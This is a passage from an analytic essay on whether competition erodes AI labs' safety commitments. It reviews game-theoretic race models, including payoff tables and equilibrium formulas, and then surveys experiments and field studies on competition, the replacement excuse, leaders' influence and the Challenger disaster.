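It is hard to tell from a single decision whether competition made a lab drop a promise. Game theorists instead imagine developers with stated aims, knowledge and options, and work out what those developers would do if they chose rationally. If the imagined developers cut back on safety, competition of that kind is enough to erode it. That doesn't show that competition did erode it at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose leaders may not resemble the developers in the model.

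The models are most useful for showing which assumptions matter. Some assumptions describe the market, such as the number of rivals and the size of the prize. Others describe the people in charge: how dangerous they think the technology is, how much they would mind a rival winning, and whether they expect the rival to hold back if they do.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which later work on AI races often cites, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

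The size of µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, teams tend to differ widely in capability, so skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. If µ is small, even a small cut in safety can decide the race.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the others. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works safely, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

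Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and letting an equally careful rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The gain from cutting the corner is therefore εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, because the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway and would now run an extra risk of ε in that case. Gain and cost are equal when

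s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with both e and n.

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', it chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams take greater risks. The most capable team still wins, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. The chance of disaster is

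1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

as long as µ is below en − e + 1. Above that point it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

When every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. A leader with a small lead therefore can't be very cautious without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. For larger µ, it is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

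For µ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who show that splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources toward speed. The 2013 model has one exception, which is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the teams are then less likely to all be weak. With µ = 4 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

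The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ for the real industry. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it assumes a single race with a finish line. At most, the direction of each factor's effect carries over to the real industry.

Enmity is the hardest factor to attribute to either commercial competition or individual choices. If the winner takes the whole market, a rival's success ruins the lab whoever runs it, so high enmity (e) reflects the competition itself. But enmity can also come from a leader who dislikes a rival or believes the rival would misuse its power. Armstrong and colleagues think people can lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. In the table, halving enmity reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero for two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, with the same technology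 and number of competitors.

### When developers can cooperate

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this to regulators, courts and customers, who penalize companies for their failures. They expected these forces to be weaker in AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex system is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay.

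All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They say they find this implausible, but they do it because most other motives would favor safety and they want to examine a bad case. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

In their analysis, a company cooperates if it keeps its spending on safety at an acceptable level, and defects if it doesn't. It can go on competing in everything else. Let q be the probability it gives to the other company's cooperating. Cooperation is rational when

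q × (payoff if both cooperate) + (1 − q) × (payoff if only this company cooperates)

is greater than

q × (payoff if only this company defects) + (1 − q) × (payoff if both defect).

Cooperation usually becomes more attractive when there is more trust (a higher q), when mutual cooperation has a better outcome, or when a company that cooperates alone loses less. It also becomes more likely when companies have less to gain from exploiting a careful rival, or when they all expect to suffer if everyone cuts corners.

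Companies and governments can change several of these quantities. A fine reduces the gain from defecting. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it, which would give a careful rival less to fear. Industries can also police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues note that observers rate the American nuclear operators' inspection body more highly than the chemical industry's voluntary program, possibly because a government regulator backs the nuclear body and can impose penalties.

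Modeling this game as a single round probably makes cooperation look harder than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. But this assumes that each company can see what the other is doing and that they agree on what counts as defection. The dispute over whether OpenAI had to apply misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex shows how easily that assumption fails, even when the policy is written down.

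### One market and two beliefs

In an invented example with two labs, much depends on what a leader believes. If both labs hold back, each earns 70. If only one races, it earns 100 and its rival earns 40. If both race, neither gains an advantage and each earns 70. But if at least one lab races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with 0.

| This lab | Rival | Expected payoff to this lab | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.5 |
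|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Races | Holds back | 100(1 − p) | 90 | 50 |
| Holds back | Races | 40(1 − p) | 36 | 20 |
| Races | Races | 70(1 − p) | 63 | 35 |

A leader who puts the risk at 10% does better by racing whatever the rival does. Racing yields 90 instead of 70 if the rival doesn't race, and 63 instead of 36 if it does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab gets 63 if both race but would get 70 if neither did.

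A leader who puts the risk at 50% would still race against a rival that races, because racing is worth 35 and holding back is worth 20. If the rival holds back, the leader does better by holding back too (70) than by racing (50), which makes this an assurance game. The game changes to this type when p rises above 0.3, the point at which racing alone is worth 70, the same as both holding back.

Customers, investors and prices are the same in both columns of figures. Different leaders therefore face different problems under the same competition, and even complete information about the market would not be enough to tell which problem a particular lab faces.

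Cooperation is not easy in an assurance game, either. In Askell and colleagues' model, a leader does better by holding back when q, the probability that the rival will hold back, is greater than 3(1 − p)/(7p), where p is the risk. A leader who puts the risk at 35% must be about 80% sure that the rival will hold back, while one who puts it at 50% needs to be only about 43% sure.

The payoff of 0 for a catastrophe in the example also counts only the loss of the lab's business. A leader who counted the deaths as well might value it at −900. Racing alone then stops being worthwhile once p exceeds 3%, because the leader would be risking a loss of 970 for a gain of 30. Two leaders who agree about the market and the risk can therefore be playing different games if one of them cares more about other people.

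### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the same point in general terms. Its author, who teaches philosophy, sets the payoff at 0 if nobody builds superintelligent AI. Winning is worth W, losing to a rival costs W, and losing control of the AI costs D. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is negative, so that holding back is better, when

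p > W/(W + D).

In the two-lab example, the gain is 30 and the loss is 70, which gives the same threshold of 30%. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, it is 1%.

The post mainly replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that the deterrence that prevents nuclear war cannot work for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear AI believe that building it is the same act as using it. If a rival builds AI in secret and keeps control of it, the other side has nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concludes that nobody would hold back unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. The post replies that 50% is the right threshold only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

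That deals with Ash's number but not with secrecy, and the post itself says verification is the hard part. With D at nine times W, a leader who puts the risk at 12% would need to be 81% confident that the other side was holding back. At a risk of 20%, the required confidence falls to 44%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the post also quotes, wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind for good, which would make any agreement unstable. If he is right, W is very large, which raises the threshold.

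Another objection is about whose payoffs belong in the table. One reader pointed out that getting superintelligence soon could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author doubted that government officials think this way but allowed that the heads of AI labs might. A leader with that motive would face a prisoner's dilemma, or simply want to race, at a level of risk most of the public would reject.

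Katja Grace has argued against the arms-race comparison for several years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) starts from an ordinary arms race in which a player loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a 50% chance that everything is destroyed if either player builds. The expected loss is now 1 for a player who builds alone, 10 for a player who holds back while the other builds, 6 for each player if both build, and 0 if neither does. Each player therefore wants to do whatever the other does, as in an assurance game.

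Grace's friends objected that racing could still be right if there was any hope of surviving and the rival had worse values or judgment. She answered with a more detailed model. In one case, uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of destroying the world, the rival puts everything into speed, and the careful player would give up a 50% chance of winning by putting everything into safety. The rival gets half the benefit of the careful player's safety work. The careful player should still choose maximum safety, because making the likely winner half as safe as possible is worth more than a chance to win unsafely. Grace says the models probably aren't very good, but they do show that a lab that doesn't race can still make AI safer, provided its rivals use what it discovers.

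*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace argues that seeing other cities do this would not be a good reason to join in, because the fact that many people are racing doesn't prove that racing is in their interest. If lab leaders use the race to justify endangering others, or to argue that rivals could never agree to stop, they need racing to be in their interest.

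The comparison is a useful check on a common inference, but it can't show that the labs are making a mistake. Unlike the cities, they have already brought in many horses, in the form of earlier models, and found a good deal of treasure. That is only weak evidence about much more capable models, but it helps explain why an intelligent leader might put p well below Grace's 50%. Leaders may also gain from racing when the public doesn't. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, but may matter a lot to researchers and investors who want fame and fortune.

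A more serious reply is that fear of catastrophe doesn't restrain anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the catastrophe enters every competitor's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when a competitor compares waiting with going ahead. In the two-lab table, for example, if the rival races, the lab gets 40(1 − p) by holding back and 70(1 − p) by racing, so racing is better for any p below 1. The leader has no reason to hold back, however great the danger, because holding back doesn't reduce it.

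This is the replacement excuse in mathematical form, and it assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the risk. If each racing lab instead brings its own independent chance p of a catastrophe, each lab expects 70(1 − p)² when both race, while a lab that holds back against a racing rival expects 40(1 − p). When p is above 3/7, or about 43%, holding back is better whatever the rival does. Safety research that helps the rival would also lower that threshold. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether one lab's restraint makes the world any safer, a factual question that can't be settled with these models. Anthropic used a collective-action argument of this kind when it dropped its pledge to pause.

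Models of countries divide along similar lines. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that they end up sabotaging each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that self-interest can lead two states to a moratorium, depending on the harm from uncontrolled AI, the gap between them and the advantage of winning. Because Root's model assumes a prisoner's dilemma, it can show what follows from that assumption but is not evidence that the two countries are in one.

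### Imitation and surveillance

Even if both labs would be content to hold back, they may not do so. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than calculating an equilibrium. They meet in pairs and race over many rounds. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start out careful and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

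A developer who ignores safety works v times as fast but loses everything with probability r. Suppose the prize for finishing first far outweighs the income along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two reckless ones share it v times sooner, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. The careful pair does better on average when

r > 1 − 1/v.

When a reckless developer meets a careful one, however, it takes the whole prize if it avoids a setback. In a population split evenly between the two types, careful developers therefore earn more, and others copy them, only when

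r > 1 − 1/(3v).

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this range, unsafe conduct spreads even though everyone would do better with precautions.

Part of that zone is an assurance game. The same payoffs imply that, once r exceeds 67%, a developer facing a careful rival has no reason to become reckless. Unsafe conduct still spreads until r reaches 78%, because it has a higher expected payoff for a developer who is as likely to meet a reckless rival as a careful one. So unsafe conduct can spread even if AI development is not a prisoner's dilemma. A variant of the game, which players tried out in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also has a wide range, from 51.5% to 92.1%, in which universal caution and universal recklessness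 are both stable.

Adding competitors enlarges the dilemma zone, since a larger group is more likely to include at least one reckless developer who wins. But if the final prize is far off and the income from each round matters more, careful strategies dominate unless both the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught are low. A leader who believes that one lab will soon win everything would therefore have more reason to cut corners than one who expects decades of ordinary competition.

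Han and colleagues measure the common good by averaging benefits over the developers in their model. Their finding that unsafe development is collectively better when risk is low therefore doesn't count the harm an accident might do to anyone else.

Because developers in this model copy successful competitors, it describes selection better than deliberate choice. It doesn't require any leader to decide that staying competitive means giving up safety.

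In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume much more calculating companies and reach a more hopeful result. Two companies that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate, g, which is slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

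Whether the companies race or slow down depends on how the danger compares with two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as an average hazard rate along the path of a race. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), and the upper one is (1 − g)α. Below the lower cutoff, neither company will stay at a safe pace for long. Above the upper cutoff, a strategy of slowing down for safety is an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not. Between the cutoffs, both outcomes are possible, and the companies may get stuck in a race even though both would earn more by slowing down.

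In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. A company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, the leader gains. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, only about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. They chose these numbers for illustration, and a real lab could lose far more. But the example shows that racing can be an equilibrium even when slowing down wouldn't ruin the company that tried it.

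They also consider companies that, like real labs, keep their newest models hidden for a time. A company that cheats can then build up a lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay is too long. In the 2013 model, by contrast, teams that knew nothing about one another were the safest, because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once. Knowing that a rival is close then gives the leader a reason to hurry, and the rival can't punish it afterward. Companies that can respond to one another over the years benefit more from transparency, since they can answer a violation by speeding up themselves. Real labs release several models a year, which fits the model with repeated choices better, although a leader who expects a decisive breakthrough soon may see the race as a single contest.

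### What the models leave to the people in charge

In the two-lab example, both leaders held the same belief about the risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that one leader, an optimist, puts the risk at 10% and the other, a pessimist, puts it at 50%. The optimist will race whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist can see this and races too, since racing then has a payoff of 35 and not racing has a payoff of 20. Both labs behave the same way, and both leaders can blame competition.

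Replacing the pessimist with someone even more worried would change nothing, because racing would still be the better response to the optimist. If a second pessimist replaced the optimist, mutual restraint would become possible, though each leader would still have to trust the other. So whether a leader can keep a safety commitment can depend on who runs the rival lab. Someone who compared leaders only at the pessimist's lab would conclude that leadership made no difference, and would miss that a different leader at the rival lab could have made it possible to keep the commitment.

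The optimist has a selfish reason to support a rule that binds both labs, because the optimist would expect 70 rather than 63 under it.

In all these calculations, the modeler chooses the values for beliefs, enmity and trust. In the real industry, these attitudes depend on people, who can change their minds, talk to rivals or act in ways that make rivals trust them less. Competition also affects all three, because it helps determine who leads the labs and because years of fighting over customers and staff can turn former colleagues into enemies.

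Lab leaders' statements about the danger don't settle which game they are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is not zero and Hassabis that it is probably not negligible. At exactly 10%, the two-lab example is a prisoner's dilemma if a leader worries only about losing the company, but an assurance game if the leader also takes the deaths from a takeover into account.

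## Experiments and industry studies on competition, leaders and conduct

Researchers can test whether competition and leadership change how people behave, and by how much. They can make some people compete while others work alone, compare firms that have many rivals with firms that have few, and follow executives from one company to the next. Most of this work is not about AI.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

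*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested whether competition makes people behave better, as Adam Smith thought markets did, or worse, as Karl Marx thought. Independent research teams each designed an online experiment in which one group competed and another didn't. The organizers randomly chose 50 of the 95 designs submitted, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organizers then randomly assigned 18,123 participants, about 400 to each design.

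The teams defined competition and morality very differently. One team gave participants five minutes to solve puzzles and paid them 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. In the competitive group, participants got another 70 pence if they claimed a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The team measured cheating as the gap between claimed and real scores. Another team had groups of 25 compete for a £10 prize in a dull computer task, then asked each person how much of 50 pence they would give to charity.

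On average, competition worsened moral behavior by 0.086 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144), which is a very small effect. If conduct in both groups follows a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen competitor behaves worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

The results also depended heavily on the design. At the 5% significance level, competition worsened behavior in seven of the 45 experiments and improved it in two. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behavior in roughly 30% of such designs. The half of the experiments that other teams had rated highest for quality showed no clear effect.

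In 26 of the designs, immoral conduct improved a participant's chance of winning, much as skipping safety tests lets a lab move faster. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference in competition's effect between these designs and the other 19, although one would expect competition to do more damage when immoral conduct helps people win. They warn that they had little statistical power to detect a difference. They also found that in four experiments people dropped out unevenly from the two groups. Without those four, the average effect shrinks to 0.066.

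These participants competed with strangers for a few minutes over small amounts of money. The study is therefore good evidence that mild competition doesn't make most people much less honest, but it is weak evidence about what people do when they could lose a company.

### The price of a mouse

A more famous experiment seemed to find a much larger effect. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants in Bonn money for letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and the experimenters kept the ones participants saved alive. When people decided alone, 46% (57 of 124) took €10 and let the mouse die. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72% of sellers (26 of 36) were willing to accept €10 or less. With several buyers and sellers, the share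 was about 76%. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

In a University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk says that traders in a large market can use the replacement excuse. Szech adds that the market made little difference for goods without moral relevance, because nobody needs an excuse to buy them.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, interpret the same numbers the opposite way. Most shoppers see a price and decide whether to pay it, without bargaining, as when they choose between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate. They argue that the person who decided alone was therefore in the typical market, rather than the pairs who haggled. They would also rather count dead mice than offers, and by that measure the two versions hardly differ, with 45.9% of the mice dying in one and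 47.7% in the other.

Against that count, Falk and Szech argued that if 46% of people would take €10, both members of a random pair would be willing only about 21% of the time (0.459 × 0.459), so a death rate of 47.7% is more than twice the expected rate. Breyer and Weimann correctly reply that this calculation is wrong, because a person who wants €14 can still trade with one who accepts €6. But their own measure also has a weakness, since the number of deaths depends on how a market matches people as well as on what they are willing to do.

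Another flaw was easier to test: participants who decided alone did so once, while traders played ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) tested students in Zurich in all four combinations of deciding alone or trading, once or repeatedly. The harm was the loss of a 60-franc donation for surgery on a leprosy patient in India, rather than the death of a mouse. The table gives the share of participants who would accept 10 francs or less to forgo the donation.

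| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Two people bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% |

The increase from 41.2% to 74.5% closely reproduces the original result, but nearly all of it comes from repetition. With the number of rounds held constant, bargaining adds less than one percentage point in one column and about five in the other, and neither difference is statistically significant.

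In Bartling and colleagues' ten-round version without bargaining, 41 of the 98 decision-makers named the same price every time. Of these, 41.5% would take 10 francs or less, similar to the share among people who decided only once. The others changed their price between rounds, and nearly all of them went down to 10 francs or less at least once. Bartling and colleagues offer moral licensing only as a possible explanation, meaning that a person who behaves well in one round may feel entitled to behave badly in another.

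A lab that has promised not to release unsafe models must decide whether to keep that promise each time it has a new model. If its leader has a 10% chance of giving way each time, and the occasions are independent, the chance that the lab will break the promise at least once in ten releases is 65%, even if competition never gets fiercer. A growing list of broken promises is therefore not enough to show that the pressure has grown.

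Markets can also produce outcomes that most people would refuse to cause, without weakening anyone's scruples. If 54% of people refuse to let a mouse die for €10, a buyer who approaches five randomly chosen sellers still has about a 95% chance of finding at least one who will accept.

### Does "someone else will" work as an excuse?

The replacement excuse combines a factual claim, that someone else will do the act anyway, with a moral claim, that this makes it acceptable to do it oneself. Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested experimentally whether people behave more selfishly when someone else could step in.

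*Social Norms and the Replacement Logic* (Bartling, 2015) reported that the possibility of someone else taking an action instead affected participants differently depending on the social norm about that action. If a clear norm condemned it, participants behaved as if they cared only about their own conduct and ignored what others might do. The working paper *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) adds that if no norm condemned the action, people were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else might do it instead.

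In 2017, Bartling and Özdemir wrote of a clear pattern. They made a more modest claim in the journal version, *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023), where they call their data "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. The idea is plausible and has some support, but it is not an established law of behavior.

Norms may not be a stable defense against selfish behavior either, because excuses for that behavior may weaken them. In a preregistered study of consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that excuses about what other people do changed how common participants thought selfish behavior was and how acceptable they thought others found it. The excuses also reduced participants' moral reluctance to act selfishly.

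It is sometimes true that if one person refuses to do something harmful, someone else will do it. In one experiment in a doctoral dissertation by Holzmann (2026), when a consumer held back from a harmful purchase, someone else could make it instead. Total harm rose, apparently because other people did step in, so one person's restraint prevented less harm. Expecting to be replaced doesn't seem to have made the participants themselves behave worse.

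Judging whether a rival would have released an equally dangerous model requires evidence about the rival's technology and plans. Whether those plans excuse the lab depends partly on how clearly the industry regards such a release as wrong. A joint pledge like the one in Seoul could make that norm clearer, but the Seoul pledge left it unclear by allowing signatories to change their approach. A lab that cites its rivals when it abandons a pledge may also make it more acceptable for labs to abandon pledges in future.

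### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of participants play a game based on the theory of AI races. The participants played as rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

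Unsafe choices also earned more points in each round, but they put the winner's earnings at risk. A winner who had always played Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the version, of losing all earnings from the game. A winner who had played Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and participants who lost the race faced none.

The payoffs below are the points a player can expect under these rules in a game of nine rounds, the average length. The last column gives the share of Unsafe choices from the second round on, among the 338 participants in the main analysis.

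| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56.4% |

At 10%, playing Unsafe is a good choice even if both players do it. At 60% and 90%, two careful players do far better than two reckless ones, and neither would gain by switching to constant Unsafe play. Yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some may have done so to protect themselves, since a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5 points.

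Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference, and participants' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict how they played. Participants did make more Unsafe choices in the 10% version. But Domingos and Han added that version after seeing how people behaved in the others, and 69% of its participants came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in risk may therefore not explain the whole gap.

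Domingos and Han's main findings come from exploratory analyses. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, which resembles the spread of bad conduct that people fear in the AI industry. In one model, a rival's Unsafe choice raises an even chance of playing Unsafe to about 70%. The preregistered model gives each pair its own general level of recklessness. Its estimated effect is less than half that of the comparable exploratory model and just misses the usual threshold of significance. The preregistered model may understate the effect, since two players who provoke each other will also look like a generally reckless pair.

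The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, participants who were behind were more likely than leaders to choose Unsafe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis doesn't account for how each participant opened the game. When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly reversed, with leaders taking more risk.

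Much of the play was also close to random. Someone clicking without thought would choose Unsafe half the time, and the paper's evolutionary model fits the data best when it assumes that payoffs hardly affect which strategies people copy. Most importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful than they would have been developing the technology alone. It gives tentative evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by acting recklessly themselves.

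### Garages and airlines

Field studies observe experienced people making decisions with higher stakes than in lab experiments. New York State, for example, requires regular car emissions tests, which private garages carry out. Car owners want to pass and garages want repeat customers, so garages have a reason to pass cars that should fail, which exposes other people to the pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages.

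Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. New garages seem to have used easy passes to win customers. They could not attract customers by charging less because the state restricts the price of a test.

This is some of the best evidence that competition can erode a safety check, but the comparison isn't an experiment. Garages choose where to open, and districts with many of them may differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues also inferred leniency from pass rates, since nobody recorded the cheating. The mechanism also depends on customers who want the rule broken. Some users of AI models want fewer refusals, but a bank that buys a model for its staff has reason to prefer a reliable one.

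An earlier study of the same trade, Pierce and Snyder's *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (2008), used more than three million tests to follow inspectors who worked at several garages. The inspectors adjusted their pass rates to those of the garage where they were working, so local management or habit mattered along with character. But the study followed employees, so it provides little evidence about the owners who set a garage's standards.

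In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose tested whether financial pressure affects airline safety, using data on 35 American carriers from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents afterward, and the relationship was strongest among smaller carriers. Poor management could cause both low profits and accidents, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that a lack of money made airlines less safe.

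Rose studied profit, which is different from competition. After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, they competed much harder on fares and routes, but the industry's accident rate continued its long decline. Federal safety rules stayed in force, and passengers avoid airlines that crash. Rose's result suggests looking at how much cash an AI lab has as well as how many rivals. If lack of money is the problem, a lab near bankruptcy should cut more corners on safety than a rich one facing the same competition.

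### How much difference does a chief executive make?

To measure a leader's influence, researchers have to separate the leader's effect from the firm's. Bertrand and Schoar did this in *Managing with Style* (2003) by following about 500 top managers who had worked for at least two large American companies. If a manager borrows heavily or buys other firms at each company she runs, the habit is probably hers rather than the company's.

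Bertrand and Schoar found that individual managers had such habits in decisions about acquisitions, diversification, dividends, debt and cost-cutting. Knowing who the managers were helped to explain these policies even after accounting for permanent differences between the companies. But a board that has already decided to expand will look for an executive who likes to expand, so the new executive's "style" may be the board's plan. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged that they could not rule this out.

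Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as death or ill health. Company policies changed no more than usual after those departures, but changed unusually often when a board had deliberately replaced the chief executive. This fits the view that boards often choose a direction and then a person to carry it out.

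Another group of researchers asks how much of the variation in company profits goes with the identity of the chief executive. Markus Fitza objected in 2014 that luck alone can produce an impressive answer. Take a company that has three chief executives in 15 years and whose yearly results are pure chance. Each executive's average will differ a little from the others', simply because a few good or bad years don't cancel out. In general, if k executives serve for a total of N years, their identities will appear to explain

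(k − 1)/(N − 1)

of the variation on average. For three executives and 15 years, that is 2/14, or about 14%, although none of them had any effect.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza had greatly understated the influence of chief executives. They used multilevel models, which give less weight to averages based on few years, and found an effect much larger than chance would produce. Fitza answered in the same journal that most of the measured effect was still luck. The dispute is about profits, and a leader with little influence on profits could still decide whether a company keeps a safety promise. Chance is an even bigger problem when comparing AI labs, because the industry has had only a handful of leaders and a few years of relevant decisions.

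Sudden deaths provide the cleanest way to measure a leader's effect, because their timing is unrelated to how the organization is doing. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) compared economic growth before and after the deaths of 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. Growth changed more than it normally does between such periods. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

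Jones and Olken found this effect in autocracies, but in democracies they detected no change in growth after a leader's death. Leaders seem to matter most when parties, courts and legislatures can't restrain them. So even if a study of many kinds of organization finds a small average effect, the effect could still be large in those with an unusually powerful leader.

### The Challenger launch

These methods all look for the influence of one person or of the market, but organizations can also drift into danger in a way that fits neither explanation well. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a booster rocket through a joint whose rubber seals, the O-rings, had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching at such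 low temperatures. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) found that managers had largely followed NASA's own rules. The usual account was that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule, and Vaughan had begun with a similar suspicion. For years engineers had found damage to the O-rings after flights, analyzed it and judged it acceptable. Each judgment then became the standard for the next, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. Budgets and schedules mattered in her account, but mostly by shaping what everyone regarded as normal.

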